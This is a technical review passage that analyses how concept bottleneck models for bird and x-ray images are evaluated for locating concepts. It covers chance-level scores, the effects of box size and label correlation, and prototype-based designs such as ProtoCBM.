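A score of 12% could mean that the model relies on the wrong region of the image, or that the peaks of the maps are unrelated to the part's location. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the score expected by chance, which Huang and colleagues do not report in their table. The estimates below are not theirs, and they assume images of 224 by 224 pixels and parts marked by single points.

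The simplest assumption is that the peak and the part are two independent points, each equally likely to be anywhere in the image. The chance that they lie within 45 pixels of each other horizontally is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{45}{224}\Big)^2\approx 0.361$$

The vertical chance is the same, so the part falls inside the box with a probability of 0.361 × 0.361, or about 13%. The figure is still about 13% if the map's coarse grid limits the peak to the centre of one of 7 by 7 cells, as in the last layer of a ResNet.

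A map that always peaks at the centre of the image does slightly better. Its box always fits inside the image, so it covers (90/224)², or about 16%, of the area and contains a randomly placed part about 16% of the time.

By this standard, most of the transformer scores are no better than guessing. Of the twelve scores for older models on transformers, seven are below 13.1% and ten are below 16.1%. The other two, both on DeiT-Ti, are the Label-free CBM's 18.4% and PCBM's 16.2%, which is above the higher level by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The order of the models on DeiT-S and Swin-S therefore means very little. Scores as low as 10.4% can arise when peaks are often near the edges of the crop, where part of the box falls outside the image.

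These scores show that, for CBMs on transformers, the peaks of the Grad-CAM++ maps carry almost no information about where the part is. The model may not be using the part, or Grad-CAM++ may be failing on this kind of network, so the scores don't prove that these CBMs use the wrong regions. ProtoCBM, which makes its own maps, scored at least 30% on all three transformers.

The chance level depends on details that the main text does not specify and on where the parts tend to be in a cropped photograph. The next table shows how much the two estimates change when one assumption is varied at a time.

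| Assumption | Random peak | Peak always at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 224-pixel image, 90-pixel box, part is a point anywhere | 13% | 16% |
| Parts occur only in the middle 80% of the width and height | 15% | 25% |
| Box of 72 pixels, as in the earlier benchmark | 9% | 10% |
| Image of 299 pixels, as in the work of Furby and colleagues | 8% | 9% |
| Part is a square of 30 pixels that must fit inside the box | 7% | 10% |

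The last two rows would put all twelve transformer scores above chance, weakening the claim that they are at chance, but both rows seem unlikely given how the earlier benchmark worked. The second row matters more. In a tight crop, parts such as the breast and belly are rarely at the edge of the image, so a fixed central peak probably scores above 16%. If it scored 25%, the vanilla CBM would beat it on only one of the eight backbones. PCBM's scores on the convolutional backbones, from 34% to 46%, are well above every figure in the table.

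Other fixed patterns could score even higher. Suppose 30% of the concepts name something on the head. A map that always peaked in the middle of the head would pass for nearly all of these concepts and fail for most of the others, so it would score about 30% without distinguishing a grey forehead from a striped wing. The local CBM of Saralajew and colleagues comes close to this pattern when trained on class-level labels, since it focuses mostly on the head whatever the concept.

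They also ran a test that a model can't pass just by favoring certain parts of the bird whatever the concept. It takes two concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checks whether the peak for the first is closer to the throat than to the belly. With class-level labels, their model scored 51.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, so its peaks hardly distinguished the two parts, even though many were close to the correct point. Running the same test on the older CBMs would show how much of their scores comes from peaks that tend to fall on certain parts regardless of the concept.

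### The size of the box

A larger box gives a higher score for the same maps. Huang and colleagues enlarged the box from 72 to 90 pixels, which increases its area by 56%, but don't explain why in the main text. Since they used one size for every model, comparisons between models on the same backbone are still fair. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because the idea of "reading a concept from the right place" doesn't determine how large the box should be.

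The results of Saralajew and colleagues give an idea of how much the box size matters. They adapted the check of Huang and colleagues to their local CBM, replacing the box with a circle, and reported the share of peaks within various distances of the part point. With class-level labels, the share was 11% within 11 pixels, 28% within 22 pixels and 42% within 34 pixels, their main threshold. It reached 54% within 45 pixels and 95% within 112 pixels. Between 36 and 45 pixels, the half-widths of the old box and the new 90-pixel box, the share rises by roughly nine points. The same model could be called good or bad at locating concepts, depending on the threshold.

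These numbers are not directly comparable with the older CBMs' scores. Saralajew and colleagues counted a case only if the concept was present, the annotator was fairly sure of it, the part was visible and the model predicted the concept. About 68,000 photograph-concept pairs met these conditions for the class-level model. They left the ordinary CBM out of this test, arguing that its global features don't provide comparable concept maps.

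A 90-pixel box is also too large to separate neighbouring parts. It spans 40% of the width and height of a 224-pixel crop, so for many birds it could contain the forehead, crown, eye, bill and throat. A "grey forehead" map that peaks on the throat would often count as correct. The box is better at separating parts that are far apart, such as the forehead and the tail, and in most photographs the "forehead::gray" map on the bird's underside would count as wrong.

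The size of the box on the actual bird also varies. If resizing turns every crop into a square, a crop of 400 by 200 pixels is squeezed horizontally, and the box covers about 161 by 80 pixels of the original. The check would then allow twice as large an error along the length of the bird as across it.

### What the peak leaves out

Only the map's peak affects the score. In the earlier two-channel Grad-CAM example, the forehead cell had a value of 1 and the belly cell 1.5. The peak was on the belly, so the result would count as a complete miss, even though 40% of the evidence was on the forehead. If the belly value fell to 0.9, the peak would move to the forehead and the result would count as a complete success, although nearly half of the evidence would still be on the belly.

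The score depends only on where a map's highest point falls, so it is unsuitable for judging how concentrated the map is. For "wing pattern", the maps of Margeloiu and colleagues covered the whole bird. Such a map passes if its highest point is near the wing and fails if that point is near the head, even when the map's values at the two places are almost equal. Measuring the share of the map's total value that falls inside the part would avoid this problem, but it would require the outline of each part, which CUB doesn't provide.

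The peak doesn't depend on how the map's colours are scaled, works for maps from different sources whose values have different units, and gives a simple answer in every case. But when a ResNet's last layer has only 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, and the peak of the enlarged map stays near the centre of the cell with the highest value. If the model responded to a small feature at the edge of that cell, the box would be about 16 pixels off in each direction, more than a third of the 45-pixel margin.

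### Images that the score does not count

For each concept, the average covers only the images that contain it. This avoids having to decide where the map for an absent concept should peak. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ leave negative evidence out of the map, so it wouldn't show the model using the forehead to tell that it isn't grey, even though the model arguably should.

The score doesn't cover false alarms. If a model wrongly predicts a grey forehead because of a grey belly, the photograph isn't in the set of images with grey foreheads, so the mistake doesn't affect the score. A user would especially want to know what misled the model in such cases. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their version of the check.

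The score does include the opposite error, because the formula covers every image that contains the concept, whether or not the model predicted it. When the model gives a grey forehead a probability of 5%, the map shows whatever slight evidence there was for the concept, and its peak counts as much as the peak for a confident prediction. Some of the misses may therefore come from maps of incorrect predictions. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this by leaving such cases out, but their results then describe only correct predictions.

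Huang and colleagues processed the concept labels as Koh and colleagues did, so some photographs are labeled "white belly" although no belly is visible in them. No map can peak in the right place on such a photograph. Huang and colleagues left out invisible parts in their earlier benchmark, but the formula for the trustworthiness score doesn't exclude them. If they counted these photographs as misses, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

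## The view that training labels decide where a concept is read

A photograph with the label "white belly" but no visible belly lowers the trustworthiness score. It also affects training, because the model has to predict the label from something other than the belly. In their 2024 paper, Furby and colleagues argue that misplaced maps come from labels like this one and from concepts that always occur together. On this view, the bottleneck design doesn't force a CBM to use the wrong region, and the same model would use the right one if it trained on better labels. Earlier map studies of CBMs had looked only at CUB, so they couldn't tell whether the fault came from CBMs or from that dataset.

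### What the labels leave open

A concept predictor trains by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\ell\big(g_c(x),\,y_c(x)\big)$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the predicted value of concept c for image x, $y_c(x)$ is its label, and ℓ measures the error. The formula does not include locations in the image. If two concepts have the same label in every training image, a detector for one predicts the other just as well. Minimising the loss therefore does not favour the right pixels, and the network may learn to detect whichever concept is easier to recognise.

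Labelling a concept as present when the relevant part is hidden is worse, because a detector can then match more labels by looking at the wrong region. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of a white-bellied species, all labelled "white belly", and the belly is hidden in 20 of them. A detector that looks for a white belly matches 80 labels, while one that recognises the species from its head matches all 100.

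Class-level labels create both problems, since any cue that identifies the species predicts all 112 concepts. If the head is the easiest way to tell species apart, a model can also use it to predict wing and tail concepts. This would explain why Furby and colleagues found such similar maps for different concepts in their 2023 study.

### The playing-card experiment

To test the idea, Furby and colleagues made a synthetic dataset in which every label is correct. Each image shows three playing cards in a line on a random background, and the cards vary in size, rotation and position. The concepts are the individual cards, such as "Four of Clubs", and the final label is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker. A card counts as present only if it is visible.

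The dataset has three versions of 10,000 images each. "Random cards" draws any three of the 52 cards. "Poker cards" balances the six hand ranks, which makes some cards appear together more often. For instance, a straight flush has only 48 possible combinations, which recur across 1,166 training images. "Class-level poker cards" uses only 11 cards and gives each hand rank one fixed hand, so every straight flush consists of the Two, Three and Four of Hearts.

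The concept predictor was VGG-11, a smaller relative of the VGG-16 in their earlier study, and they trained it five times on each version. Average concept accuracy was 99.93% on random cards, 99.91% on poker cards and 99.99% on class-level poker cards. They then made LRP maps and computed, for each concept, the share of positive relevance that fell on the right card:

$$P_c=\frac{R^+(\text{named card})}{R^+(\text{all three cards})}$$

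If the three cards are about the same size, a map that ignores the concept should score about one third. A network with the same architecture but no concept training scored 30% to 40%. For the CBMs trained on random cards and poker cards, most concepts scored 70% to 80%, and the correct card received only 10% to 30% of the negative relevance. With class-level labels, most concepts had a low share of relevance on the correct card, even though concept accuracy was nearly perfect.

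Accuracy supports the random-card result independently of LRP. When the cards are drawn at random, the other two cards are almost no help in predicting whether the Four of Clubs is present. A model that always predicted "absent" would be right for 49 of the 52 concepts, or 94.2% of the time, so a model with 99.93% accuracy must be using the card itself. The 20% to 30% of positive relevance on other cards may therefore be mostly an error of LRP. This argument fails with class-level labels, because a model can then reach perfect accuracy without using the named card.

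### Why the Four of Clubs succeeded

Three class-level concepts did have a high share on the right card: the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades and the Five of Clubs. Furby and colleagues explain the Four of Clubs result by the fact that it appears with different cards in different hands, with the Four of Diamonds and Four of Spades in one and the Three of Hearts and Five of Diamonds in another. They write that the model can't separate the Two, Three and Four of Hearts because those cards always appear together.

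In the paper's list of hands, this holds only for the Two and the Four, because the Three of Hearts also appears in the straight. A more exact rule is to check whether the hand contains another card that never appears without the named one, since that card could stand in for it. The table applies this rule to the list.

| Card | Hands that contain it | Cards that can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
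| Two of Hearts | Straight flush | Four of Hearts |
| Four of Hearts | Straight flush | Two of Hearts |
| Three of Hearts | Straight flush, straight | Two or Four of Hearts, in the straight flush |
| Six of Diamonds | Flush | Nine of Diamonds |
| Nine of Diamonds | Flush | Six of Diamonds |
| Four of Diamonds | Three of a kind, flush | Six or Nine of Diamonds, in the flush |
| Ten of Hearts | Pair, high card | Five of Clubs, in the pair |
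| Five of Diamonds | Straight, pair, high card | Ten of Hearts, in the pair and high card; Five of Clubs, in the pair |
| Four of Clubs | Three of a kind, straight | None |
| Four of Spades | Three of a kind, high card | None |
| Five of Clubs | Pair | None |

The three cards without a stand-in are the three with a high share. A model can label "Two of Hearts" correctly throughout training by using only the Four of Hearts, so a model could learn to use the right card only by luck. For "Four of Clubs", a model that used any other single card would sometimes be wrong.

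Furby and colleagues doubt the result for the Five of Clubs because the maps for "Five of Diamonds" and "Ten of Hearts" also highlight that card. But the Five of Clubs can stand in for only these two concepts, so their maps don't show that the model misreads the Five of Clubs. However, the rule explains the results only after the fact and covers only eleven cards. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a network combines several cards.

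This is strong evidence for the co-occurrence part of the argument. The architecture stayed the same and every label was correct, yet the maps moved to the wrong cards when the hands became fixed. The experiment doesn't test hidden parts, since every labelled card is visible. Poker cards did as well as random cards, which shows that class-level labels don't always fail and that concepts don't have to be completely independent.

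A concept value could contain information about other concepts even when its map was correct. Furby and colleagues trained small helper networks to predict each card from the concept values. A helper could use the value for "Four of Clubs" alone to accurately predict the Six and Nine of Diamonds, which never appear in the same hand as that card. Their overall measure of excess or missing information, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.26 for class-level poker cards, 0.21 for random cards and 0.19 for poker cards.

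### Chest x-rays

Playing cards are flat, distinct and easy to recognise, so Furby and colleagues also used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays. Their concepts were 13 observations, such as an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain observations as present. Some labels are therefore wrong even in this instance-level version.

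For the class-level version, they selected the most common combination of three, of four and of five present observations. These datasets had 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images. The concept predictor was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet.

They made the maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed along with Grad-CAM. It takes the enlarged Grad-CAM map, which gives the rough location, and multiplies it pixel by pixel with a map from guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels but drops negative gradients at each activation layer. The product has finer detail than Grad-CAM but keeps Grad-CAM's location errors, because a pixel where the Grad-CAM map is zero stays at zero however large its gradient is.

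Furby and colleagues compared the maps with outlines that radiologists drew for Saporta and colleagues' chest x-ray benchmark. In their main example from the instance-level model, the maps for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) fell mostly inside the outlines. The map for an enlarged heart covered part of its outline, and the map for support devices missed its outline. The model also failed to predict support devices in that image, so this example doesn't show which part of an image it uses when it predicts them correctly.

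The instance-level maps differed clearly between concepts, while the class-level maps highlighted similar areas for every concept present in an image. Even the best average share of positive relevance inside the outline was just under 40%. Instance-level training did better for some concepts, such as consolidation and atelectasis, and class-level training for others, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues suggest that a single shared map can score well on the concept whose outline it covers and badly on the rest.

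These shares can't be compared with the 70% to 80% for playing cards, because the x-ray measure divides by the relevance in the whole image. An evenly spread map would score 40% for an outline that filled 40% of the image and 2% for one that filled 2%. Without knowing how much of the image each concept's outline fills, a reader can't tell whether a share just under 40% is good or poor. The shares of positive and negative relevance were also almost the same, so the measure shows little about which pixels raised the concept score.

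The models were also much less accurate than the card models. Average concept accuracy was 75.2% for the instance-level version and 57.8%, 62.1% and 63.6% for the class-level versions with three, four and five concepts present. Predictions for some instance-level concepts were no better than guessing. In the sequential model that produced the maps, the AUC was 0.91 for lung opacity but 0.50 for lung lesion. AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. If the model hasn't learned a concept, a map can't show where the model reads it.

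In the class-level models, the concepts that were present had an AUC of 1.0, and most others had no AUC. This suggests that the present concepts always occurred together and the others never occurred. One detector could then predict all the present concepts, so similar maps were almost inevitable. The comparison illustrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence about CUB, where most pairs of concepts are weakly correlated.

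In the abstract of the first version, Furby and colleagues presented the x-rays as demonstrating that CBMs can learn semantically meaningful concepts in real-world applications. In the later text, they concede that the instance-level models do not use the right features consistently. The x-ray results support the smaller claim that varied labels lead to different maps for different concepts, but they don't establish that those maps highlight the right regions.

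### How much correlation is too much

The class-level datasets are extreme cases. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) varied the correlation between two concepts gradually in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They generated images of two to four 3D shapes and trained ResNet-18 to predict which of six shapes were present. In one series, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces) occurred together more and more often, while the other shapes remained uncorrelated.

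Their measure is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of labels. It is 1 if the labels always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. When each concept is present in half the images, it has a simple form:

$$r = 1-2d$$

where d is the share of images that contain exactly one of the two concepts. Heidemann and colleagues call these images independent samples. They are the only ones that penalise a model for confusing the two concepts.

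On uncorrelated test images, accuracy stayed high throughout for the torus but dropped for the icosphere when the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier with less training data. By the formula, a correlation of 0.9 leaves about 500 independent samples in a set of 10,000 images. At a correlation of 1, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%, because it had learned the easier shape and used it to predict both.

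Accuracy on a test set with the same correlation as the training data didn't reveal the problem. For one model with a correlation of 0.89, Heidemann and colleagues also compared accuracy on independent samples with accuracy on the rest, removed the shape from the image to see whether the prediction changed, and played the pointing game with Guided Grad-CAM maps. All three checks indicated that the model had not learned the icosphere properly. Removing a shape doesn't rely on an attribution method, so its agreement with the pointing game supports the Guided Grad-CAM result.

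They also trained the usual CBM concept predictor on CUB and grouped 5,095 pairs of concepts by correlation. Only 119 pairs had a correlation above 0.6, while 4,011 were between −0.2 and 0.2. Accuracy on independent samples was lower for the more strongly correlated pairs, as in the experiment with shapes. In one photograph, the model still confidently predicted three bill concepts after the researchers removed the bill, and two of the three after they removed the whole head.

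Pairwise correlation doesn't fully explain the misplaced bird maps. The most strongly correlated pairs in CUB are mostly the same colour on neighbouring or overlapping parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. Confusing these would move the evidence only a short distance, often too little to detect with the 90-pixel box. It wouldn't move the evidence for a grey forehead to the underside of the bird. The link between concepts and species better explains such large errors, because it lets the model use any part that identifies the species. Heidemann and colleagues recognise that a model can exploit more complex relations than pairs.

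One of their results also counts against blaming the data alone. When the cube and the torus always occurred together, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder was not correlated with either. Training a separate network for each concept on the same data raised that accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, so sharing one network between concepts had caused most of the error.

### What wrong labels do

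Furby and colleagues also blame inaccurate labels, which Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied separately in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels reduced species accuracy from 74.3% to 57.7%, and flipping 40% reduced it to 4.0%. Concept accuracy fell less sharply, from 96.5% to 85.4% with 40% of the labels flipped.

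The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy on this group was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the others. Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are affected most, and arithmetic supports this. If 10% of birds have a concept and 40% of the labels are flipped, 6% of the birds are correctly labelled "present" and 36% wrongly so, which means only one "present" label in seven is correct.

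They also report that concept alignment, a measure of how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%. They did not measure where in the image the models read the concepts, and they treat the standard CUB labels as clean even though some of those labels describe hidden parts.

Random flips differ from the errors that Furby and colleagues have in mind. A random flip can't be predicted from anything in the photograph, so it makes the right region less useful without making another region more useful. When a hidden belly is labelled "white", the error is predictable from the species, so the model can predict the label from the head. The study by Park and colleagues shows that CBMs are sensitive to wrong labels, but it is only indirect evidence about misplaced maps.

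### Whether real data can meet the conditions

Furby and colleagues recommend that concepts be uncorrelated unless the correlation is intended, and that a labelled concept always be visible. But real data rarely satisfy these conditions. A bird's belly and breast often share a colour, and one disease can cause several findings on an x-ray. Heidemann and colleagues note that real datasets usually contain more than one strongly correlated pair of concepts.

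This is a serious objection to the remedy but not to the diagnosis, because correlated labels can cause misplaced evidence even if nobody can collect uncorrelated ones. The shapes experiment also makes the remedy look less demanding, since several hundred exceptions to the correlation were enough for the model to learn both shapes. When exceptions were scarce, at a correlation of 0.94, giving them more weight raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% in a network trained for that concept alone.

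With class-level labels, however, the link between species and concept has no exceptions, so reweighting the images can't help and the labels have to change. Saralajew and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from real photographs that this works. They trained their local CBM on CUB with class-level and instance-level labels. The image patches that activated a concept most strongly matched the named parts better in the instance-level model, especially for bill shape and wing colour, whereas the class-level model often relied on the head here too. The patches cover only a few concepts, but Saralajew and colleagues report that their measurements of location agree with them.

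The Alignment Forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* describes CUB's original instance-level labels as "rather messy". Koh and colleagues introduced the majority vote to clean them up. Park and colleagues found that mistaking one label for another in the same group, such as one wing colour for another, harmed CBMs about as much as random flips did. Going back to the original labels may therefore improve where concepts are read but make the concept predictions less accurate. Having experts relabel each photograph would avoid this trade-off but cost much more.

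Removing correlations isn't always desirable either. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments with coloured digits, a stronger correlation between number and colour raised concept and task accuracy, because a model could predict the number from the colour. It also made human corrections of the concepts more effective. A doctor may likewise use one finding to judge whether another is likely. Relying on correlations may suit someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it is a problem for someone who takes "the digit is a 7" to mean that the model recognised the shape of a 7.

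In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, PCBM scored much higher than the vanilla CBM on the same bird photographs when both used convolutional backbones, which further limits the labels view. When labels leave several regions equally useful, they don't determine which one a model will use, so the model's design can still matter. Furby and colleagues allow for this when they suggest adding another constraint where better labels are not available. Heidemann and colleagues propose one such constraint, showing the model where the concept is in a few of the training images.

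## Models that produce their own concept maps

An ordinary CBM uses the whole image to predict every concept, so an attribution method is needed afterwards to identify which regions mattered. Huang and colleagues propose ProtoCBM, which predicts concepts from identifiable cells of the feature map. The values it computes for those cells also serve as its localization map, so it doesn't need Grad-CAM. Its trustworthiness score ranged from 42.4% to 70.5% across the eight backbones, and on each backbone it scored higher than every older model.

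Several later CBMs also produce their own concept maps. Some, like ProtoCBM, are trained with loss terms that act directly on the maps. A better location score for these models could mean that the model predicts concepts from more relevant parts of the image, or only that training has shifted the areas the maps highlight.

### From average pooling to prototypes

Huang and colleagues designed ProtoCBM to avoid average pooling, which they suspect caused the older models' low scores. Averaging could favour the wrong region. For example, suppose that in a feature map of 49 cells, one forehead cell contains a strong cue for "grey forehead", with a value of 1, and 20 belly cells contain a weak correlated cue, with a value of 0.3 each. The forehead then contributes 1/49 to the average and the belly 6/49. If the model took the maximum instead, the forehead cell would decide the result.

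ProtoCBM takes the maximum. Its design follows ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, from 2019, and it works in four steps.

1. The backbone turns the image into a feature map, with a vector of 64 numbers in each cell.
2. The model compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors of the same length that it learns in training. The similarities between one prototype and all the cells form that prototype's map.
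3. It keeps only the highest value in each prototype's map:

$$a_j(x)=\max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(z_{uv},\,p_j\big)$$

4. A linear layer computes each concept's score from the 2,000 values:

$$s_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{2000}\omega_{cj}\,a_j(x)$$

Here $z_{uv}$ is the vector in cell (u, v), $p_j$ is a prototype and $\omega_{cj}$ is the weight of that prototype for concept c. The prototypes have no names, and one for "grey forehead" might come to respond to grey feathers, a head outline or anything else that helps predict the labels.

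To draw a concept's map, Huang and colleagues take the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept and average their maps:

$$l_c(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in\mathrm{Top}_{10}(c)} l_{p_j}(x)$$

This map is closer to the model's computation than a picture from a separate method, but it isn't the same as the computation, because the prediction uses all 2,000 prototypes. If the top ten prototypes had weights of 0.5, the others had weights of 0.01, and all the activations were equal, the top ten would contribute about a fifth of the score. The paper's main text doesn't give the actual share.

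The map also averages where the prediction takes maxima. Suppose two prototypes with equal weights have these similarities in three cells:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average map | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The prediction uses the 0.9 in cell A and the 0.9 in cell C, but the average map peaks in cell B, which contributed nothing to the prediction. The trustworthiness score depends only on the peak, so this concept's score would be based on cell B.

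### Aligning the feature map with the photograph

Like a Grad-CAM map, a prototype's map is reliable only if each cell of the feature map describes the part of the photograph at the same location. Huang and colleagues note that critics had doubted ProtoPNet's explanations because the cells might not match their locations in this way, and they add two training losses to encourage the match.

The cross-layer alignment loss compares the last feature map with one from an early layer, which is closer to the pixels. It computes the similarity between every pair of cells in the deep map and does the same for the corresponding patches of the shallow map. The two tables of similarities should match:

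$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLA}}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big\|\phi(z_d^{(e)})-\phi(z_s^{(e)})\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the table of similarities, $z_d$ is the deep map and $z_s$ is the shallow one. The index e is the window size and E is 2, so the loss compares single cells and then 2-by-2 windows. Training treats the shallow side as fixed, so this term changes the deep map to fit the shallow one. For example, a bird's two eyes look alike at a small scale, so their deep cells should be similar, while a head and a wing look different at a larger scale.

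Early layers mostly respond to colour and texture, which could be a drawback for some concepts. On a white bird, the forehead and the belly may have almost the same early-layer features. The loss then pushes their deep cells to be similar too, although "white forehead" and "white belly" need different cells. Comparing larger windows should reduce this problem, because a forehead and a belly have different surroundings.

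The cross-image alignment loss uses a transformed copy of the photograph, such as a mirror image or a rotation. If the photograph is mirrored, its feature map should be mirrored as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CIA}}=\big\|f(\mathrm{Aug}(x))-\mathrm{Aug}(f(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the feature map and Aug is the transformation. Huang and colleagues hold the second term fixed during training, so that the network can't reduce the loss by shrinking all its features to zero.

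This loss alone wouldn't make cells local. If every cell contained the average colour of the whole photograph, mirroring would change nothing and the loss would be zero, yet the map would contain no information about location. The cross-layer loss would penalise such a map, because its cells would all be identical while the patches beneath them differ. Together the two losses rule out more than either alone, but they still allow a cell to combine its own patch with information from elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues make the general point that training losses of this kind encourage locality without guaranteeing it.

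### Prediction alignment

Even with a well-aligned feature map, a model can read a concept from the wrong part if two concepts often occur together. Huang and colleagues address this with a prediction alignment loss. They sort the concepts into ten groups, each of which contains the concepts that belong to one region. For every concept, the loss computes the centre $k_c(x)$ of its map, which is the average position of the cells weighted by their map values. One term pulls the centres within a group together:

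$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grp}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ \sum_{c\in C_i}\ \sum_{\substack{c'\in C_i\\ c'\neq c}}\|k_c(x)-k_{c'}(x)\|_2^2$$

Another pushes the centres of different groups apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}=-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ \sum_{j\neq i}\ \sum_{c\in C_i}\ \sum_{c'\in C_j}\|k_c(x)-k_{c'}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here T is the number of groups, $C_i$ is the set of concepts in group i, and the loss is the sum of the two terms.

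For example, one group might contain "white forehead" and "grey forehead", with maps centred at (3, 2) and (5, 2), and another might contain "white belly", with its map centred at (4, 5). The grouping term is 4 and the division term is −10, so the loss is −6. If both forehead maps move to (4, 2), the grouping term falls to 0 and the division term becomes −9. The loss drops to −9, so training favours the move.

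The loss contains no part locations, so it would also be −9 if the forehead maps sat on the belly and the belly map on the forehead. Only the concept labels can lead the model to the right arrangement. Huang and colleagues are therefore correct that they train without location annotations. But the groups specify which concepts share a part, and the loss uses this to move the centres of the maps. The trustworthiness score is then computed from the peaks of the same maps. None of the older models in the benchmark received the groups.

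The division term also rewards any increase in distance, up to the edge of the grid. This works for the forehead and the belly, which are far apart, but it would push neighbouring parts such as the throat and the breast further apart than they are on the bird.

### What each loss added

The table shows how the trustworthiness score changed as Huang and colleagues added the losses one after another. Each value is a percentage averaged over four training runs.

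| Backbone | Prototypes only | With cross-layer loss | With prediction loss too | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 43.2 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.2 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.9 | 49.6 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 45.1 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 34.7 | 36.5 | 44.7 | 47.2 |
| DeiT-S | 34.5 | 37.4 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
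| Swin-S | 30.2 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 42.4 |

Averaged over the backbones, the cross-layer loss added 4.5 points, the prediction loss 10.1 and the cross-image loss 3.8. The prediction loss, which moves map centres according to the concept groups, thus accounted for more than half of the gain from the losses. The amounts might have differed if Huang and colleagues had added the losses in another order.

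With prototypes only, the average was 40.7%, compared with 18.9% for the vanilla CBM. This 21.8-point gap is larger than the gain from all three losses, but the comparison changes both the model and the source of the maps, since the vanilla CBM's maps came from Grad-CAM++ and ProtoCBM's from its own prototypes. Applying Grad-CAM++ to ProtoCBM as well would separate the two effects, but the main text reports no such comparison. The evaluation of *CFM*, a vision model with built-in concept maps, has a similar limitation. *CFM* (2026) compares those maps with layer-wise relevance propagation maps for two rival models that have no built-in maps.

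The results on DenseNet-121 also weaken the case against pooling, because PCBM pools its features and still scored 46.4% with Grad-CAM++, slightly more than the 45.9% of ProtoCBM without its extra losses. The prototypes made a much clearer difference on the three transformers, where the older models scored about as well as guessing.

ProtoCBM achieves better location scores with almost no drop in accuracy. With all three losses, its species accuracy was between 78.6% and 83.7%, and it was more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts on five of the eight backbones. On ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 77.2% with prototypes only to 78.6% with all three losses.

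The prediction loss could in principle fall without changing most of a concept's evidence. The loss acts on a map made from ten prototypes, so those ten could move to the correct part while the other 1,990 continued to draw on the rest of the bird. Huang and colleagues provide one piece of evidence against this. Blanking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy more in the full model than in the version without the losses.

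### Local patches by design

The local CBM of Saralajew and colleagues takes the idea further, because each cell depends only on its own patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Each concept has its own learned vector $p_c$ and its own projection $z_c$ of the features, and its score is the best match over all patches:

$$s_c(x)=\max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_c(u,v),\,p_c\big)$$

The concept score is the highest value in this map, so ProtoCBM's gap between the map and the prediction disappears. There is also no question of whether a cell contains information from elsewhere in the photograph.

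The restriction reduces accuracy. With class-level labels, a similar model on an unrestricted ResNet-50 predicted concepts with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for patches of 33 pixels, 84.0% for 17 and 76.2% for 9. Very small patches can't show a whole shape or a pattern that spans several feathers. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the goal should be evidence that matches what a user expects for a concept, not the smallest possible patch.

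Exact maps didn't ensure correct locations either. The class-level model relied heavily on the head. Even with instance-level labels, the map's peak was near the right part in only 8% of cases for tail concepts and 4% for legs, compared with 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. These results show that a perfectly aligned model can still use the wrong region, although Huang and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to use the right one because that region's features predict the concept best.

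### Maps from a convolution and cross-attention

In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also argue that CBMs rarely connect concepts with the right image regions. Their model uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder to produce a feature vector for each position and a summary vector for the whole image. A 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weights at every position, turns the feature vectors into one map per concept. The model separately compares the summary vector with each concept. A cross-attention module, which learns how strongly to combine its inputs, then merges the maps and the comparisons into the concept scores. To get a map for a class, Zhang and colleagues add up the concept maps, multiplying each by that concept's weight for the class.

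Unlike Grad-CAM maps, these maps help compute the prediction. But they don't fully explain it, because the summary vector also contributes and contains information from the entire image. The main experiments also use a vision transformer, whose layers mix information between positions before the convolution is applied.

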